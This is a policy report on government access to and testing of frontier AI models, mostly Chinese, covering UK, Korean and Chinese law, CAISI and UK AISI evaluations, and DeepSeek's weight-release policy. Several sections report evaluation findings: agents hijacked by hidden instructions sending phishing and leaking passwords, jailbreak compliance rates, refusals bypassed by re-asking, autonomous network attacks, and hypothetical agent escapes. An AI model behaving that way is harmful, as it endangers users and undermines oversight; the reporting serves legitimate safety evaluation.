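It is unclear whether the 2026 bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, would let an agency test a model without the developer's consent. It is also unclear which developers the bill would cover and how far it has advanced.

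A compulsory scheme has drawbacks even for people who want more testing. Developers might delay useful models while a government office worked through a queue, and a department holding the weights of every frontier model would be a very attractive target for spies. But the Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and its testers could work at the developer's own site to avoid collecting the weights in one place.

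### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parliament has never passed a law setting out the institute's powers. The institute can't demand a model, a document or an interview from anyone, and it has no legal remedy if a developer stops responding.

The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, committed it to seeking suitable legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill several times and, as of early December 2026, has published no frontier AI bill that would give the institute the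 power to compel access to models.

Kyle's version would have had a modest effect. It would have required a company such as OpenAI to keep a promise it had already made, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have made no known promise to UK AISI that a law could make binding. To cover them, Parliament would have to impose the duty on every developer that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Britain.

British regulators have some compulsory powers over particular uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers search engines and services where users share content, including some chatbots. The Act applies to foreign services with enough British users. Ofcom can require a service to carry out a test and let officials watch the results remotely. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

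Ofcom's power to order a test is more explicit than anything in current American laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. But it can use its powers only for online safety, such as keeping illegal content off a service and protecting children. It could ask how Grok responds to requests for abusive images, but it would struggle to justify testing whether an unreleased model can break into a power company's computers. It also can't simply pass its powers to UK AISI.

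### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can cover a foreign developer that has no office there.

Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a domestic agent, a representative in Korea who deals with the authorities. A company with no Korean address needs one if it meets any of these tests:

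- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

A developer that is popular in Korea but earns little there could therefore still need an agent. The agent's failures count as the developer's own, so the developer has some reason to choose a competent one. It is unknown whether any of the four Chinese developers has appointed one.

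The safety duties cover far fewer companies, because they apply only to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. By the estimate above, Kimi K3 also falls below the 10^26 threshold.

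When the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand materials from the company and send officials to inspect records and other items on its premises. It can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. These powers do not clearly require a developer to provide API access or a version of the model without safeguards, though an official could argue that a model is one of the items open to inspection. Korean officials also cannot enter offices abroad, such as one in Beijing.

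The ministry also has less to investigate when a model falls below the compute threshold. Generative AI services must tell users they are dealing with AI, whatever the model's size. Officials could therefore question DeepSeek about its labels, but would have much weaker grounds for asking whether its model can find software vulnerabilities.

A company that fails to appoint an agent, or ignores an order to correct a violation, faces a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The EU's €15 million ceiling for model providers is several hundred times higher. The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, and to limit investigations during that time to exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

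Korea may still get more cooperation than one would expect from those figures. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy when the country's privacy regulator objected under a different law, and a company that wants Korean customers has reasons to avoid a public dispute with the ministry. But the maximum fine is so small that a developer could easily pay it rather than show officials its safety records.

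## What can a government learn about a model without the developer's help?

A government can learn a lot about a model that is already public, sometimes more than its developer has disclosed. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested Chinese models, though neither has legal power over the companies that made them.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of Zhipu's model from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used Zhipu's recommended settings and a compressed version of the weights, because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its own customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI reproduced two of Zhipu's published test results before running its own tests. These included tests of hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Zhipu had published no results.

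CAISI didn't need the developer's permission because an open licence gives a government laboratory the same rights as anyone else. DeepSeek, for example, has invited users to "freely download and deploy" its models. A public API also lets officials test a model, but the developer can read every question they send. When officials run downloaded weights, the questions stay on the government's servers.

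### CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first big study of this kind in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

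CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading and sending email, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on frontier American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

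CAISI tested the models' responses to harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The study also had a political purpose. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to check the results. Anyone can repeat the public tests on the same models, but not the tests CAISI keeps private. CAISI's later findings were less favorable to American companies. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so not every Chinese developer's models share the poor security of DeepSeek's 2025 models.

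CAISI also measures how closely models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this agreement.

### How far behind is DeepSeek V4 Pro?

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded, in a study published in May 2026, that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with models released two months earlier.

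To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an unknown ability and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI reports ability in points, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving any given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI got the eight-month figure by finding an older American model, GPT-5, with about the same ability as V4 Pro.

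| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
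| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

Almost all of the gap comes from three benchmarks. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, are not public. One explanation is that V4 Pro saw questions like the public ones in training, which inflated its public scores. Another is that the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate good models, since scores are capped at 100%. Both are probably partly true.

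Critics object that independent indices show a steadier gap between American and Chinese models than CAISI's study does. The choice of benchmarks affects the result. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so one hacking benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. In its defence, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. But outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

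UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external figures that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, with the gap narrowing over two years. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the top of that range, though the comparison is slightly different because not every open model is Chinese. The outside data doesn't settle the argument, so it seems safest to treat CAISI's figure as one reasonable estimate.

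### UK AISI's tests of hacking ability

In a narrower study from July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

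UK AISI concluded that the open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

| Model | What the institute measured | Comparable earlier model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
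| GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes that result more convincing. UK AISI gives less weight to results from its simulated networks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task.

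V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but UK AISI got around this by asking again. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro did not get as far as the best models, but low prices will matter more as cheap models improve.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

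Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the two institutes, came out between those dates, on July 23, 2026.

The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They haven't disclosed how they accessed the model or whether Moonshot helped. They may have been unwilling to send their private tests to someone else's servers, but this is a guess.

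K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, but it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

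K3 also completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

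The institutes published this four days before anyone could download K3. If the result had been alarming, they could have warned Moonshot before the release but could not have stopped it.

### What outside testing misses

Officials usually start testing too late to affect a release. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's report is dated July 8. During those three weeks, anyone could download the model, and no government had publicly assessed it.

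The weights also reveal little about the training data. DeepSeek states that it strictly complies with intellectual property and privacy law when it collects this data. A tester can sometimes get a model to recite a passage from a book, which suggests that the book was in the training data, but a model that doesn't recite the passage may still have been trained on the book.

Internal incidents are harder still to detect. If an agent broke out of a test environment at DeepSeek, studying the published weights would not reveal it. A tester might find that the model could escape, but not that it had done so. Nor would the published weights reveal models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

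Developers' own test results would fill some of these gaps, but Chinese developers publish few. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but that its scope and timing are unknown.

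Tests on downloaded weights also don't cover the safeguards on the developer's own service. CAISI warns that its GLM-5.2 results, especially those on security and safeguards, might have been different if it had tested the model through Zhipu's API. It also reports that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models, but it tested the American models with their filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any added filters. This is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could get from running GLM-5.2 at home, though it could misrepresent Zhipu's chatbot.

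Testers can underestimate an open-weight model too. CAISI didn't test versions edited to stop refusing, and UK AISI didn't tune the models for their best performance, but criminals might use models modified in both ways. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack step by step, so its refusals probably didn't hinder it much in the hacking tests.

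Even these studies relied partly on cooperation from American companies. To compare capabilities, CAISI used non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the filters off. With the public versions, refusals might have lowered the American models' scores, making the Chinese models seem closer to the frontier than they are.

### Could a developer lock the testers out?

A developer can't take back weights that a government has already downloaded. It could forbid government testing in the licence for its next model, but to enforce this it would have to find out about the tests and probably sue a government agency, which doesn't seem worthwhile.

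The developer has much more control over an API. It can refuse government customers, ban the publication of test results or close an account without giving a reason. It is unknown whether the API terms of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu contain such rules, and none of them is publicly known to have blocked a government tester.

A developer could easily block a government's test account. A new account that sends thousands of hacking questions in a week looks much like a criminal's, and an automated abuse filter might suspend it without anyone at the company knowing whose it was. Officials could use a contractor or buy access through a cloud company that resells the model. The cloud route works well for an open-weight model, which any cloud company can host, but Alibaba controls a closed model such as Qwen4-Max no matter who sells it.

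A developer that recognised the testers' account could also leave it open and give the testers a safer version of the model. The testers could check for this by sending the same questions from several unconnected accounts and comparing the answers, though small differences would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary randomness.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than the contract. An institute can't send questions based on classified knowledge to a server in Hangzhou, so it would have to use less sensitive questions and accept a weaker test.

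### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. It had previously committed to releasing all its model weights. It now sets conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, and may withhold them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

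DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes how DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each area and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
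| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek must also consider releasing an L2 model's weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if DeepSeek judges a risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

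The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. The red lines are based mainly on expert judgment, according to Actualno, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one.

DeepSeek's testing policy is sensible. Before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters on its own service, because people who download the weights won't have those filters. It also assesses the downloadable weights and the hosted service separately, so it can offer a model through its API while keeping the weights private.

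However, the tiers are relative. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking than DeepSeek's next one, DeepSeek's model is only L1 for cyberattacks, no matter how dangerous it is. This makes some sense, because a second model adds little risk if attackers can already download a better one. But two developers that both reasoned this way could keep raising the limit for each other.

DeepSeek's risk management policy may change little for now. A model four to eight months behind the frontier is L1 or L2, so DeepSeek could still publish it. The policy will matter if a DeepSeek model catches up with the frontier in one of the four areas, and governments would most want to download that kind of model. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also questions whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

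If DeepSeek withheld the weights, officials could test the model only through the API. They could no longer fine-tune it, inspect its inner workings or hide their questions from DeepSeek, which could close their account. If DeepSeek published a version with the dangerous capability removed, officials could download that version but might learn little about the original. Alibaba and Tencent have already released models with reduced hacking ability, Actualno reports.

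Downloading a developer's open models can reveal little about its best model if the developer keeps that one private. In its latest releases, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private but opened a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December, according to TechNode. A government can study the smaller model closely and still not know how well Qwen4-Max can hack.

Other Chinese developers could follow, for safety or commercial reasons. The Chinese government has also contributed substantially to the growth of open-weight models, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that its support may not continue.

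## What does Chinese law require of Chinese developers, and what does it forbid?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu can't offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China until it has passed a security assessment. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no such requirement. Chinese law also restricts what these companies can give foreign officials, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed new limits on sending the weights of powerful models abroad.

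### Filing a model with the regulator

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other central government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

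Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". This sounds narrow, but it covers almost any public chatbot, because users can ask it about politics. In practice, the process has four steps:

1. The developer assesses the model itself or hires an outside body to do it.
2. It sends the CAC's provincial office the assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
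3. Officials run their own tests, and the provincial office passes the case to the CAC's headquarters.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the service gets a number that it must display to users.

The CAC counted 346 services that had completed the process by the end of March 2025. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting models from Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies through the review, sometimes at the company's own office. The Chinese government therefore has a kind of access to Alibaba and Moonshot that no Western government is known to have obtained.

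Officials can also inspect a service after launch. Under Article 19, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must give "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't mention weights or source code, but an official could easily argue that "necessary" support includes them, and the provider would probably not challenge that interpretation in court.

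The main gap is in Article 2, which excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) summarises this as an exclusion for research and internal applications. Moonshot could therefore train a model and use it internally for months without filing it. A model sold only to foreign customers also seems to fall outside the Measures.

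### What the assessment tests

The assessment mostly covers the content a model generates. The Measures require that content to uphold "core socialist values", and a February 2024 technical standard set pass marks for this and other requirements. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
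|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions. The last test keeps developers from protecting themselves with a chatbot that refuses every question mentioning China, which would be useless to customers.

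In November 2025 a national standard took over most of these requirements from the 2024 standard. Neither standard sets a pass mark for a model's hacking ability or its ability to help someone make a pathogen. The 2024 standard only directs developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a fuller, voluntary framework on such risks, including loss of control. It is unknown whether any binding rule since then requires tests for catastrophic risks.

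The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a basis for writing stricter rules, but it doesn't itself require developers to run a particular test or hand over a model. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, about €1.2 million.

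The Chinese government may therefore know much more about how Kimi answers questions on Tiananmen Square than about whether it can attack a power grid. Chinese security agencies may run their own hacking tests, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, but any test results would be secret.

### Data stored in China

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law prohibits organisations and individuals in China from providing "data stored within the territory" to "foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies" without approval from the Chinese authorities. If the AI Office asks Moonshot for internal records, Moonshot's lawyers will probably look at this article first.

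The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which clearly includes a safety report on a server in Beijing or a file of model weights. It doesn't define "foreign law enforcement body", but in Chinese usage the term covers ordinary regulators as well as police. Lawyers therefore tend to assume that it includes an authority that can investigate and fine companies, as the European Commission can. That seems the better reading, but no court is known to have applied it to the Commission's AI Office. A subpoena from the US Commerce Department would raise the same question.

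Querying a model through an API differs from requesting stored records, because the official receives a newly generated answer that any paying customer could also get. Article 36 also does not cover data stored outside China. If Alibaba keeps logs of its European customers' use in its German data centres, the AI Office could request them without the article applying.

The article probably doesn't cover CAISI or UK AISI either, since neither can punish anyone. A Chinese developer could therefore find it legally easier to cooperate with a voluntary testing institute than with a regulator, though it is unlikely to cooperate with an American institute.

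Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has nearly the same wording but covers only personal information. It would not normally apply to a summary of hacking tests, but it could matter if the AI Office asked how a developer monitors misuse, because records of users' conversations would contain personal information.

Both articles allow disclosure with approval, but neither sets a deadline for the authorities to decide. A developer could apply on the day it received a European demand and still have no answer when the European deadline passed. The maximum fine for breaking Article 36 is 5 million yuan, about €600,000, far below the EU's €15 million. But Chinese authorities can also suspend a company's business or revoke its licence without a foreign court's help.

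European judges may have little sympathy for a developer in this position. In 2024 the Commission demanded emails stored on servers in China from European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand and accepted that the Commission can ask for information held outside the EU. This was an interim decision in a subsidy case, but the AI Office would surely cite it.

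### The ban on helping foreign investigators

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, responded to the Nuctech investigation by issuing regulations against "improper" foreign jurisdiction. Under the *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Xinhua, 2026), officials consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or its companies. If they find the measure improper, "no organization or individual may implement or assist in implementing" it.

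The Justice Ministry has published two such findings, both against the EU's use of its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate companies that may have received unfair state support. The finding on Nuctech came on May 15, and the one on JD.com, an online retailer that was buying the German electronics group Ceconomy, came on August 19. The ministry complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China", according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*.

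The ministry would see an AI Office request in much the same way, especially if the office asked for training records or source code. The EU could cite its strong connection to a model sold to Europeans, but an equally strong connection didn't help it when the issue was the purchase of a company that owns shops across Europe.

JD.com's case also shows how quickly Beijing can act. The Commission opened its in-depth investigation on May 28 and sent formal objections on July 22, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau. The ministry issued its ban four weeks later. Five days after the ban, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, including some to Chinese companies. No finding against the AI Act is publicly known, so the ban doesn't currently apply to those requests. But developers that answer them can't be sure that answering later requests will be legal.

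A company can ask the Chinese authorities for permission to comply with a banned measure to a limited extent. It must explain the facts and show that special circumstances make compliance necessary. Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed its letters "Simple request for information". This may have made permission harder to get, since Chinese officials could ask why the company needs to answer a simple request.

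The regulations could also affect people outside China. In a 2026 note for foreign banks, the law firm Han Kun says foreign organisations that promote or take part in an improper measure could face entry bans, frozen assets in China, and bans on Chinese companies sending them data or doing business with them. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, adds that violations can lead to civil, administrative and criminal liability. On this wording, a European evaluator hired by the Commission to test a Chinese model could face these restrictions if Beijing had declared the evaluation improper, and might turn down the job for that reason alone.

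China's older blocking rules, issued by the Ministry of Commerce in January 2021, matter less here because they apply when a foreign measure improperly restricts a Chinese company's normal trade with a third country. A European request for a Chinese company's documents doesn't restrict such trade.

When China and another state both claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, the April regulations allow them to settle the matter through treaties or consultations between their authorities. There is no public sign that the EU and China have tried this for AI models.

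### New limits on exporting model weights

In the summer of 2026, officials and companies were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. The Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and others, and the talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*).

On October 16 the Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export a large model's weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, architecture design and certain training methods. A model is covered if it meets any one of three tests.

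| Test in the draft | Chinese models that meet it, according to ChinaTalk |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations of training compute | No released model as of October 20 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models and ERNIE 5.0 |
| In the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Unclear, but potentially many |

ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the draft's threshold. The parameter test will probably matter more, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

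Accounts of the draft differ on whether the parameter test applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) includes this condition, but ChinaTalk's description does not. If the Straits Times is right, a developer could perhaps avoid the controls by keeping such data out of its training set.

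*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft would let foreigners keep using covered models through APIs, websites and apps. Putting a covered model on a server abroad, however, would count as an export. Huxiu had argued in August that a Chinese company running its model on a European cloud might be exporting both technology and data. The draft largely confirms the point about technology.

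Weights that are already public are outside the controls, so nobody needs a licence to test Kimi K3. New open releases would get automatic licences, so the developer could go ahead once it had registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. However, the licensing step would make it easier for officials to block releases later. The Commerce Ministry justifies the controls partly by the danger of models that write malicious code on their own. On that reasoning, Beijing would be most likely to hold back the models that foreign governments most want to download.

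The licensing rules were still a draft when the consultation closed on November 15, and it is unknown whether the ministries have finalized them. A temporary duty to register exports took effect at once. It applies when a Chinese company sells or licenses a listed technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them for use overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The system has not stopped any known release so far.

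It is unclear whether giving a model to a foreign regulator would count as an export. China's existing technology trade rules define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a developer could argue that obeying a European order is none of these. But the new registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, so the ministry evidently has transfers other than sales in mind. A careful company would ask the ministry before sending anything.

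### What a developer could give the AI Office

Here is how the main Chinese rules would probably apply to three kinds of request for a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

| Chinese rule | Internal documents | Weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Needs approval if stored in China | Needs approval if stored in China | Probably allowed |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Needs approval if they contain personal information | Probably not covered | Probably allowed |
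| Draft export controls | May need a licence if they reveal the architecture or training methods | Need a licence if the model is covered | Allowed |
| April 2026 regulations | Allowed unless Beijing makes a finding | Allowed unless Beijing makes a finding | Allowed unless Beijing makes a finding |

These entries are not equally certain. The approval requirements and the effect of a Justice Ministry finding are in the text of the law. Other entries rest on reasonable legal opinions that the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body and that a model's answers are not stored data. The export column could change with the final text.

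API access is the easiest kind of access for a Chinese developer to give, and it would let the AI Office run most hacking tests. Officials might also get a version without safety filters through the API, since the weights would stay in China. But a special version for a foreign government would attract more attention from Beijing than an ordinary account. The AI Office would find it much harder to get the training records it needs to check a developer's compute figure.

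A developer that didn't want to answer could also use these laws as an excuse, citing Article 36 without ever applying for approval. The AI Office should at least ask for a copy of the application.

### What the United States and China agreed

Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by sharing results directly. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

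Nothing made public about the agreement provides for sharing test results. The closest thing is US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark in November that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, which means sharing methods. For example, each side might explain how it set up a simulated company network for a hacking test without disclosing how any model scored.

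The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) mainly tests models' content, including whether it reflects socialist values, and those results are of little use to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If the two governments ran similar tests, a result that a Chinese developer gave the CAC could also be useful to CAISI.

The incident channel may do more. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said it would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and attacked an American company, Chinese officials could explain that it was an accident. But they would first have to know about the escape, and a model that its developer uses only internally may never have gone through the filing system. The definition of an incident is also unclear. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term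 covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who the contacts on each side would be.

Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel again at a summit on November 18 and 19. What they agreed there is unknown. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had called a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The EU and the United Kingdom are not part of the dialogue.

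### Foreign models in China

China can keep an unfiled model away from its public without the foreign developer's cooperation. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, the CAC can have network operators and others take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules. In practice this means blocking the service, which is easy because the government already filters the country's internet traffic.

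App stores also help with enforcement. In August 2023, shortly before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store, but it later refused Berlin's request to remove DeepSeek's app.

No general-purpose chatbot from Meta, xAI or Mistral is publicly known to have completed the Chinese filing. To file one, a company would have to make the chatbot pass the political tests and let officials question the company about its training data. Foreign firms have found it simpler to use a local model. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China.

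Foreign open-weight models are harder to exclude, because a Chinese company can download one and build on it. Under the 2024 standard, providers that built a public service on someone else's model were supposed to choose one that had been filed, which would rule out an unfiled Llama or Mistral model. It is unknown how strictly officials have applied this. The rule doesn't stop a company from using Llama internally or a Chinese government laboratory from downloading the weights and testing them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.
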